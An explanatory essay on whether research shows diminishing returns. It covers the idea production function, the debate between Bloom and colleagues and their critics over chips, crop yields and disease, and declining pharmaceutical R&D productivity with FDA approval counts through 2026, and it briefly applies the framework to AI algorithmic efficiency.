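# Diminishing returns to research, and whether AI has been an exception

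## What does it mean for research to have diminishing returns?

Research has diminishing returns when each further unit of effort, such as a year of a scientist's work or a new piece of laboratory equipment, yields less progress than the one before. Economists have looked for this pattern in computer chips, crops, medicine and whole economies, and they usually find it. The pattern is harder to test for in artificial intelligence. The field advanced very fast between 2020 and 2024, but AI companies were buying computing power as well as hiring people, so the speed alone is weak evidence of how much each researcher achieved.

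A technology can improve at a steady rate for decades while the number of people improving it multiplies. The density of transistors on computer chips, for instance, kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s while research effort grew eighteenfold. If each researcher had remained as productive as before, the rate of improvement should have risen sharply. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so if growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

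Research productivity here means the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate forever. Bloom and his co-authors tested whether research productivity is constant because most growth models of the preceding decade had assumed it was.

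### Counting researchers

The "effective" number of researchers is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, or the number of people the budget could hire if all of it went on salaries. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If it spends half the money on equipment, it employs only 500 scientists but still has 1,000 effective researchers, because the equipment also counts as effort.

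Dividing research spending by wages matters because both rise as an economy grows. Dividing growth by raw spending would show falling productivity even if a constant number of researchers kept growth constant. Using wages also partly adjusts for talent. If a field has already hired its best people and starts hiring weaker ones, the weaker ones earn less and so add less to the count of researchers.

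That last step is shaky because pay varies far less than ability does, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, earned 25,000 dollars a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about a fifth more than the average man with a four-year degree. If a software company lured away ten brilliant engineers who produced all the ideas in an industry, the industry might replace them with a thousand ordinary engineers at a fifth of the salary. Its wage bill would rise twentyfold, and the method would record a twentyfold rise in research effort. Guzey and colleagues admit that they have no solid data on whether chip research lost talent this way. But the error could be large, and it would run in the opposite direction in a field that was gaining talent.

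Deciding whom to count is probably a bigger problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) illustrates this with chess programs, where the input could be the people working on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from so few people, so the choice of count changes the estimate of productivity. A headcount of programmers also misses the computing power used in their experiments. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they could not work out how to add together research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

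### The idea production function

To say how fast research productivity falls, and why, economists use a formula that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation that Erdil and his co-authors use, with S for research effort, it reads:

$$g_A = \theta \, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level of the technology, g_A is its growth rate, and θ is a constant. The exponents carry the argument.

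The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress. If people duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. At 0.75, doubling the staff raises the rate of progress by only about 68%. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results, partly because nobody agrees on the right value. They also suspect that duplication is worse when a field doubles its staff in a single year than when it grows gradually. When they repeat the analysis with λ at 0.75, the declines in research productivity shrink by roughly a quarter, but nearly all of them remain.

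The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further percentage gains become as the technology advances. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where the next fish takes longer to catch the more you have already caught. But researchers also build on what their predecessors found, and β measures the net effect. β is positive if researchers' achievements grow less than proportionally with the technology, even if they achieve more than their predecessors in absolute terms. For example, an engineer might add twice as much as an engineer did a generation ago, but to a technology that is now four times better, so the percentage gain is half as big.

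If a technology improves at a constant percentage rate, the right-hand side of the formula has to stay constant as well. The S term grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, written g_S. The A term shrinks at β times the growth rate of the technology. The two must cancel:

$$\lambda g_S = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_S}$$

The returns to research, r, is the percentage by which a technology improves when cumulative research effort rises by one percent. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so we can estimate r by dividing the technology's rate of improvement by the growth rate of yearly effort.

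However, the ratio is reliable only when both growth rates have been steady for a long time, and it cannot separate λ from β. A field with a lot of duplicated work and plenty of easy finds left can have the same r as a field with neither. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than λ = 0, which would mean that effort made no difference. Hardly anyone believes effort makes no difference, but the poor fit does mean that a published value of r often depends more on the assumed formula than on the data.

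A hypothetical industry starts with 100 effective researchers. Its research effort grows 5% a year and its technology improves 10% a year, so r is 2.

| Year | Effective researchers | Growth per year | Growth per researcher (percentage points) | Level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 0.100 | 1 |
| 14 | 198 | 10% | 0.051 | 3.8 |
| 28 | 392 | 10% | 0.026 | 14.4 |

Research productivity, or output per researcher, halves about every 14 years. The technology nearly quadruples over the same period, consistent with an r of 2, which means that each doubling of research effort produces two doublings of the technology. Most people would call this field thriving, even though its research productivity is falling. Research productivity would stay constant as the staff grew only if β were zero and r infinite.

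### Why progress need not slow

Nothing in the table slows down, because hiring makes up for the falling output per head. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Clancy makes the same point about technology since the 1970s, saying that if ideas have become harder to find, society has also put more effort into finding them.

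If the same industry, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, stops hiring and keeps its staff at 100, growth gradually slows but never reaches zero. It falls from 10% a year to 5% after twenty years. By then the technology is four times better than at the start, while continued hiring would have made it about seven times better.

Hiring more researchers compensates for falling research productivity, but it also causes part of the fall. More researchers advance the technology faster, and a more advanced technology is harder to improve, so research productivity will drop quickly in a field that expands quickly, even if its returns diminish only mildly. This seems to have happened in chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the whole American economy, even though research productivity fell somewhat faster in chips. The speed of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how depleted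 a field is, and β or r is a better one because it compares the fall with the progress the field made.

### Percentages or fixed steps

All of this measures progress in percentages. Guzey and his co-authors object that nobody has shown that ideas should be measured this way, and give the example of a hypothetical wheat field. In 1970 it yields 100 bushels an acre, and the yield is growing 3% a year. By 2010 it yields 270 bushels, and growth has slowed to 2% a year, with the same number of researchers throughout. Measured in percentages, research productivity has fallen by a third. But the annual increase has risen from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4, so each researcher adds 80% more bushels than before.

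Whether research productivity rises or falls can depend on how we measure it. Using the chip data, Guzey and colleagues calculate that it fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number.

The formula shows when the choice between fixed steps and percentages matters. With λ at 1, fixed-step progress per researcher is proportional to A raised to the power 1 − β. If β is between 0 and 1, fixed-step progress per researcher rises as the technology advances, while percentage progress per researcher falls. This is true of chips, with a β of 0.2, and of the invented industry in the table, where output per researcher nearly doubles every 14 years when measured in fixed steps. If β is above 1, progress per researcher falls on either measure. The estimate for the American economy may have other problems, but it is well above 1,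 so it implies diminishing returns on both measures.

Bloom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that ideas have no natural unit and that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century and they want to know what sustains that growth. Percentages are the right measure for that question, but they don't show whether a single good idea now takes more thought than it used to. Newspaper accounts of the finding tend to confuse the two questions.

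A more awkward complaint concerns how Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress. They switch from percentage growth to a fixed unit, years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise linearly. Guzey and his co-authors reply that if the measure is chosen to match the path of past progress, measured output will always look roughly constant, and the conclusion will depend only on whether the number of researchers rose. This is a fair criticism of comparing the medical and chip results as if they measured the same thing, but it weakens the main claim less. As Bloom and colleagues say in their response, if it takes exponentially more research to sustain linear growth, sustaining exponential growth must be even harder.

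For new cases, Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure of technology that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. For a given series, that might be the raw number, its logarithm or its exponential. Applying this rule takes judgement, but analysts who use it must at least justify their choice of measure before drawing a conclusion from it.

### Romer and Jones

The assumption that Bloom and colleagues tested comes from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 article *Endogenous Technological Change*, which later won him a Nobel prize. Earlier models treated technological progress as coming from outside the economy. Romer wanted to explain it as the product of paid research, so he needed a formula for how research adds to knowledge. For simplicity, he assumed that the yearly output of new designs is proportional to the research workforce multiplied by the stock of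 existing designs. On this view, an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer a century ago because today's engineer can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems.

Dividing Romer's formula by the stock of designs gives a growth rate that depends only on the research workforce. In the notation above, λ is 1 and β is 0. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question that his theory could not settle, but he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

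If Romer's formula held, a growing research workforce would make growth speed up. Jones checked whether it had. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the Roots of Progress website, quotes his figures. The United States had under 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly 1 million by 1987, but the growth rate of income per person rose by nothing close to fivefold. The essay also repeats a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander. Growth was around 2% a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since risen about 25-fold, so on Romer's formula the economy should now be growing 50% a year.

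Jones kept most of Romer's model but let β be greater than zero. In Romer's version, a government that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's version, growth rises only temporarily, though the economy ends up permanently richer than it would have been. Long-run growth equals r times the growth of research effort, and because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, it ultimately depends on how fast the population grows. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, Romer said he thought Jones was right that a model needs diminishing returns or some other brake to fit the long-run record.

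Other economists defended the idea that research productivity is constant by arguing that a bigger economy makes more kinds of product. The number of researchers per product may therefore not have grown at all, and each product could still be improving at a constant rate per researcher. National totals cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies.

### The vocabulary for AI

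Applying the same formula to AI requires a few more terms. Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips perform, counted in operations (FLOP). Training compute is used to produce a model, experimental compute is used for research runs that do not directly produce a released model, and inference compute is used to run a model once it exists. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods or better data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a company with ten times the training compute and methods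 three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The paper applies Jones's formula to AI by using algorithmic efficiency as A. Research effort then has to include experimental compute and the inference compute of models that do research, as well as human researchers.

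## How much more research does it take to improve chips, crops and survival from disease?

To study individual technologies, Bloom and colleagues chose cases where they could measure both research effort and its results: the density of transistors on chips, the yields of four American crops, and deaths from cancer and heart disease. They also studied new drugs, individual companies and the whole American economy. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy credits the paper's fame more to this evidence than to its test of growth models.

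Research effort rose in every case in the table below, and research productivity fell in all but one. But the amount of progress that came with the extra effort varied widely. A doubling of research on chips came with a roughly 34-fold rise in transistor density, while a doubling of research on corn seed came with about 13% more corn per acre.

| Case | Years | Growth of output per year | Growth of effort per year | Halving time of research productivity | r |
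|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 10 years | 5.1 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 7.8% | 7 years | 0.18 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 11 years | 0.33 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 1.2% | 7.9% | 9 years | 0.15 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 16 years | 0.24 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 5.9% | 21 years | 0.24 |
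| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.4% | 1.3% | none (it rose) | 1.1 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 11 years | 0.20 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 21 years | 0.53 |
| All cancers, publications | 1975–2006 | yearly gain rose 3.4% | 4.0% | 116 years | – |
| All cancers, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | yearly gain rose 3.4% | 8.5% | 14 years | – |
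| Breast cancer, publications | 1975–2006 | yearly gain fell 1.1% | 5.7% | 10 years | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | yearly gain fell 1.1% | 9.0% | 7 years | – |
| Heart disease, publications | 1968–2011 | yearly gain fell 0.1% | 3.6% | 19 years | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | yearly gain fell 0.1% | 7.1% | 10 years | – |

The r column shows the growth of output divided by the growth of effort. The growth figures for each crop are calculated from the β that Bloom and colleagues report for it. For disease, output means the years of life saved in a given year, so the table shows how that number changes over time. Bloom and colleagues don't calculate β for disease because its value would depend on the choice of unit, and r has the same problem. The halving times for cancer are calculated from their detailed results, which differ slightly from their summary.

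### Chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer's processor doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues chose the transistor count over the cost of computing or its performance per watt because it is the original and best-known version of the law. They assumed that the count grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 onwards, rather than measuring its growth each year. This rate is equivalent to doubling every two years if growth compounds continuously (with annual compounding, the rate would be 41%).

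Research effort is measured by the number of effective researchers. This is the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, divided by the average earnings of male American graduates. The companies include Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year.

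Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. Research effort doubled roughly every ten years, and transistor density doubled five times in each of those decades.

An r of 5 is consistent with an 18-fold fall in output per researcher. Density grew by a steady 35% a year, so output per researcher fell exactly as fast as the number of researchers rose. It would have fallen just as fast if density had grown by a steady 3.5% a year, but r would then have been 0.5.

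With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, the idea production function implies that if the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, growth in transistor density would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014. Density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of about three millionfold. Bloom and colleagues think companies kept hiring because almost every industry uses computers, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to pay for less productive research.

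#### Which companies to count

The 18-fold figure includes all research at companies such as Intel, much of which has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, research effort rises eightfold rather than 18-fold, which puts r at about 7. Counting all spending at specialist companies instead, but only half at conglomerates and newer makers of products such as memory chips, gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6.

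Counting Intel alone produces a 347-fold rise, which mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a giant. The figure is nearly useless as a measure of the field, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research spending in the sample in 1971. Any count that follows a few young companies has this problem. Missing research at companies that have since disappeared would cause a milder version of it, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include once-important companies such as Fairchild.

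Bloom and colleagues also considered help from outside the field. A discovery in materials science might improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. But such help would make chip researchers look more productive, so it could explain a decline in their productivity only if it had been greater in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was.

The result also holds up under other measures of wages and output. More people go to college than in 1971, so the average graduate's wage may understate the rise in pay for a graduate of the same ability. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds one percentage point a year to wage growth to correct for this, and research productivity still falls 5.8% a year. It also replaces transistor counts with the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry,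 meaning the growth in its output that extra labour and capital do not explain. For 1975 to 2011, this gives a β of 0.3 and so an r of roughly 3, which is lower than 5 but still far higher than for nearly any crop.

#### Could the decline be an illusion?

Guzey and colleagues try to show that a few plausible assumptions could eliminate the remaining eightfold rise in research effort. They point out that semiconductors are now used in solar cells, sensors, cameras and power supplies, so even a semiconductor patent may have nothing to do with transistor density. If the number of such uses doubled, the relevant research effort rose only fourfold.

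Their best point about the chip data comes from an employee of two of the companies in the sample, who wrote to them that only a fairly small group of companies drives density forward. They also found that the 2014 data include 102,000 effective researchers at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, although these companies design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. But that number comes from the broad count, so the patent weights behind the eightfold figure may already exclude some of these researchers.

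Next, Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best engineers left for software companies, and that this cut the number of ideas per person to a quarter of what it had been. That would cancel the remaining fourfold rise. They base this on a study of mathematically gifted young people, in which the most gifted were 6 to 18 times as likely as the slightly less gifted to reach milestones such as a patent or a scientific doctorate. Those results are weak evidence about the average output of an entire industry. Guzey and colleagues also report starting salaries for software engineers of $102,000 at Intel and $187,000 at Google, which suggests that Intel does lose out on talent. But dividing by wages already corrects for some of that loss.

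Finally, they suppose that chip companies have grown old and bureaucratic, and that this doubles the number of researchers needed for the same result. If bureaucracy halves what an engineer gets done, research productivity really has halved, so this doesn't correct the count. The decline would have a cause other than a shortage of good ideas, which matters for deciding what to do about it.

Together, these assumptions turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half. Guzey and colleagues do not believe this result themselves, and they call it extremely unlikely that the required number of researchers stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really thinks that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Both sides therefore accept that effort rose but disagree about how much. I put more weight on the eightfold figure than on the 18-fold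 one, and a fourfold rise is possible.

If research effort rose fourfold, it grew 3.2% a year, which would put r at about 11. If the critics are right about the count, the returns to chip research have been even higher than Bloom and colleagues thought.

The data end in 2014, so an r of 5 describes the four decades before then, not chips in 2026. Bloom and colleagues say people are always discussing a slowdown in Moore's law, and that a real one would strengthen their finding. A slowdown would also lower r. If density doubled every three years while research effort kept growing 6.8% a year, r would settle at about 3.4.

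### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure output for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat as the harvest per acre planted on American farms. They smooth out the effects of weather, then average the growth over the following five years. They measure research effort as public and private research spending divided by the graduate wage. The narrow measure of effort covers only work on the seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds work on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

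Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed rose 23-fold while the growth of corn yields slowed by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. Wheat followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. For cotton, research productivity rose, because yield growth nearly tripled while research rose only 1.7-fold on the broad count.

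These shifts in growth make r less exact for crops than for chips. Bloom and colleagues derive β from the fall in research productivity, so where growth has slowed, 1/β is lower than the ratio in the table. For corn seed, it is 0.14 instead of 0.18. That difference is very small compared with the gap between corn and chips. Although research productivity halved over fairly similar periods, 7 years for corn seed and 10 years for chips, r is nearly thirty times higher for chips.

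Cunningham and colleagues express diminishing returns as an elasticity, the percentage by which a technology's yearly improvement grows when its level rises 1% and the research workforce stays the same. It equals 1 − β in the idea production function. If it were 1, a constant workforce could sustain exponential growth forever. They describe it as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which fits crops much better than chips. The β values of Bloom and colleagues imply 0.8 for chips and −3.5 for corn on the broad count. A negative value means that as yields rise, each researcher adds fewer bushels, not just a smaller percentage.

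If crop yields rise by the same number of bushels each year while the number of researchers multiplies, the gain per researcher must fall in bushels as well as in percentages. This greatly weakens an objection from Guzey and colleagues, who complain that Bloom and colleagues measured yields in percentages even though yields have grown by about the same amount each year.

Their other, stronger objection is that weeds and pests evolve resistance, so yields would drop if research stopped. If each new herbicide works for ten years and researchers invent one every ten years, yields never rise, even though the researchers are as inventive as ever. Some of the growth in agricultural research has surely gone into maintaining yields in this way. But for maintenance to explain the whole decline in research productivity, it would have to grow much faster than research as a whole. If maintenance had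 taken a constant half of all research on corn seed, the other half would still have grown 23-fold.

The figures for individual crops are also less precise than they appear. According to the online appendix, the split of private seed research between crops is based on data from only eight separate years between 1960 and 2001, with linear interpolation for the years in between. There was no direct data on how private spending on crop protection was divided between crops, so Bloom and colleagues averaged three indirect measures. This makes the cotton result too uncertain to rely on, because its sign depends on whether crop protection is counted.

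Figures for American agriculture as a whole avoid the problem because they don't have to be split by crop. The appendix's estimates of β, using total factor productivity as output, range from 1.5 to 2.8, depending on the wage measure and on whether effort includes research outside the United States. That corresponds to an r of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates still support steeply diminishing returns in farming, even if the 52-fold figure for corn is unreliable.

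### Cancer and heart disease

Measuring medical progress takes an extra step, because a lower death rate from one disease matters more if the disease is common and kills people young. Bloom and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the years of life saved:

$$\text{years saved} = \text{share of deaths from the disease} \times \text{years lost per death} \times \text{percentage fall in its death rate}$$

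Suppose a disease causes 20% of deaths, and the people who die of it lose an average of 15 years of life. If its death rate falls 2% in a year, the gain is 0.2 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people. The actual figure for all cancers was around 60 in the 2000s, down from a peak of more than 100 around 1990.

Data on research spending by disease are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by counting the scientific publications labeled with each disease in PubMed, a database of medical literature. A narrower count includes only publications on clinical trials. Other economists often treat publications as the output of research instead.

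In 1985, each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years to less than one. Both declines followed a substantial rise in research productivity between 1975 and the mid-1980s, which leads Bloom and colleagues to suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find before they get harder.

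Over the full period from 1975, research productivity for all cancers fell almost fivefold when effort is measured in clinical trials, but only 1.2-fold when it is measured in publications. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 0.75), productivity per publication rose slightly instead. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, though, since scientists may write more papers about the same amount of work.

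Guzey and colleagues found another inconsistency in the death rates. Bloom and colleagues use the chance of dying within five years of diagnosis for cancer, but deaths among everyone aged 55 to 64 for heart disease. So if fewer people develop heart disease, perhaps because they smoke less, that counts as research progress, but a drop in new cancer cases doesn't.

According to a comment in the computer code, the original calculation also used overall death rates for breast cancer, but these turned out to have risen between 1975 and the early 1990s. The comment attributes the rise to fewer people dying of other causes, so that more lived long enough to get cancer. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the switch away from death rates was made purely to get tidy results. That seems too harsh, since survival after diagnosis is a reasonable way to judge treatment. But choosing a measure after seeing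 the results weakens the evidence, and this one leaves out prevention, which is also a goal of medical research.

They also question measuring research output in years of life. The risk of dying rises steeply with age, so adding a year of life may take more ideas at 80 than at 60. They calculate that if life expectancy rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

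Medicine is therefore the weakest of the three case studies. The falls in research productivity for breast cancer and heart disease are large enough that some real decline is likely, at least in years of life saved per study. The figures for all cancers combined are compatible with almost no change.

### Old technologies and new ones

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly because data existed for both output and effort. They also looked into solar panels, faster aircraft, internal combustion engines and genome sequencing. They dropped genome sequencing partly because cheaper computers had helped lower its price, and they saw no good way to combine research on computers with research on sequencing. Guzey and colleagues find this arbitrary, since modern chip factories also depend on computers. Leaving out a technology that improved quickly with help from another field may bias the sample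 towards cases where research productivity fell, though one missing case could not overturn the results for chips or corn.

A broader problem is that every technology in the sample was already established when the data began. Guzey and colleagues write that economists doing the same study one or two centuries earlier would have looked at mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes. They might have found diminishing returns in each, but they would have missed the transistor. Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Data on chips, crops and diseases can't answer that question, so he and his co-authors turn to figures for the whole economy.

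## Is each new drug still costing more to develop?

The drug industry has one of the longest records of falling research productivity, starting in 1950. Drug companies have since adopted molecular biology, genetics and now AI, which makes the record useful for studying Bloom's question of whether new fields make up for the slowing of old ones.

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The result halved about every nine years, a trend they called Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. By 2010 the average new drug cost $2.17 billion in research, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical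 industry*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, estimates that the number of new drugs per dollar has fallen roughly a hundredfold since 1950, which implies that a new drug cost about $22 million then.

The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for most of this period, so nearly all of the fall came from rising spending. A hundredfold rise over sixty years is about 8% a year, close to the growth of research effort on chips. But chips improved rapidly as research effort rose, while the number of new drugs each year stayed roughly the same.

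Eroom's law counts every drug as one step, and each dollar buys fewer drugs in absolute terms, so the dispute over percentages and fixed steps hardly matters here. But measuring research in dollars exaggerates the decline somewhat, because researchers' wages rose faster than prices. Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers instead, and find that research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new molecules per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. Eroom's law, with its halving every nine years, would have meant a 17-fold fall by 2007, so most of the decline remains when researchers are counted instead of dollars.

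The cost of any particular drug is much less certain than the trend. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. Wouters and colleagues used public data and found a median of $985 million for drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, but they had figures for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data from ten large companies and estimated an average of about $2.8 billion. Large companies may run more expensive trials, and DiMasi and colleagues also assumed that more drugs fail during development.

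### Why drugs became so expensive

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the whole Beatles catalogue and the old records cost almost nothing. Drug companies are in a similar position, because a drug works just as well after its patent expires, but generic copies often end up costing around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one has to improve on cheap pills that doctors already trust. An idea for a new antidepressant is therefore less likely to make money than it used to be, even if such ideas are no harder to find.

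Regulators also became more cautious. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for drug approval in 1962, and later scandals led to further requirements that were rarely removed. Scannell told Pablo Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that he might now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what society expects of them. Doctors in the 1950s treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive but would horrify people today. Some of the fall in productivity therefore came from improvements in safety and consent, which a count of drugs leaves out.

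A third cause was companies' habit of responding to setbacks by spending more. Drug research was unusually profitable from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so they could afford to add staff, and a large budget was a mark of status. Scannell thinks something similar is happening in cancer research today, where high American prices have attracted so much capital that many companies are pursuing the same few biological targets. He hasn't seen a proper analysis of the returns, but if he is right, this is the duplication that a low λ represents in the idea production function.

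The last cause was too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening. In the early 1970s James Black's team developed drugs against stomach acid partly by testing compounds in live animals. Each test was slow and expensive, but it measured acid production, side effects and how the body handled the compound all at once. Later, companies screened huge libraries of chemicals for those that bound most tightly to a single protein, and tested for other properties only afterwards. The potent compounds they found often turned out to be bad drugs for other reasons. Despite the new tools, the share of drugs that succeeded in clinical trials stayed flat for fifty years.

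Scannell later proposed an explanation. Before a drug reaches patients, researchers test it on a model of the disease, such as a mouse or a dish of cells. He argues that the model's "predictive validity" matters most, meaning how well its ranking of candidate drugs matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. By his calculation, raising the correlation between the two rankings by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times more compounds. So the cost of DNA sequencing could fall even faster than the cost of computer chips did without making new drugs cheaper.

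This also connects the last cause to the first. Researchers used good models, such as animals with bacterial infections, to find good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, which made further research on the same diseases unprofitable. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor. As in Jones's fishing pond, the remaining problems are harder, in this case partly because researchers lack good models for them.

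It is unclear how much each cause contributed. All four pushed costs in the same direction over the same decades, so their effects can't be separated using the trend alone. Scannell complains that researchers have listed many causes without ranking them.

### What changed around 2010

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had stopped falling around 2010. It had risen modestly since then, and yearly approvals roughly doubled. *The endless frontier?*, also from 2020, argues too that productivity had recently increased. But fewer patients were eligible for each new drug, partly because companies were working more on rare diseases.

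Ringel and colleagues give genetics much of the credit. If a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build a laboratory model that reproduces the fault. Such a model is more likely to predict what will happen in people. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. In 2020 the success rate in clinical development was 32% for rare-disease drugs, compared with 9.8% for all drugs.

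Drugs for rare diseases could explain most of the rise in approvals. The FDA gives "orphan" status to drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. In 2025 it approved 46 new drugs, of which 23 had orphan status. The other 23 are about as many as the FDA approved each year before 2010. Some of the earlier drugs were for rare diseases too, so this comparison overstates the effect. If a quarter of those earlier drugs were, orphan drugs would account for about four fifths of the increase.

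However, the shift towards rare diseases can't explain much of what has happened since 2015. Orphan drugs already made up 21 of the 45 approvals that year, according to *Profitability and Market Value of Orphan Drug Companies*. And a drug for a rare disease isn't necessarily a smaller achievement. The 2025 approvals included the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening disease of the heart and muscles. That may well be a bigger advance than another drug for high blood pressure. Whether the recovery was real depends on whether you count drugs or the patients they can help.

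Financial measures don't show much of a recovery. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but now it spends more on research than it earns in profit. Profits once grew fast enough for companies to keep paying for less productive research, but since about 2000 they haven't. Scannell thinks recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, though the new weight-loss drugs may have raised them a little. An analysis in *PharmacoEconomics*, reported in the Endpoints News article *As Biden signals interest in linking drug prices with R&D costs*, also found that costs per new molecule were still rising. Timing may account for some of the disagreement, because companies spend much of the money years before a drug is approved.

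### Approvals and spending up to 2026

FDA counts of new drug approvals extend the record well beyond Ringel's paper. The table combines the yearly totals in *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) with the agency's running list, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*. Both leave out most vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate FDA centre handles.

| Year | New drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 |
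| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 59 |
| 2019 | 48 |
| 2020 | 53 |
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 54 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to 9 October | 46 |

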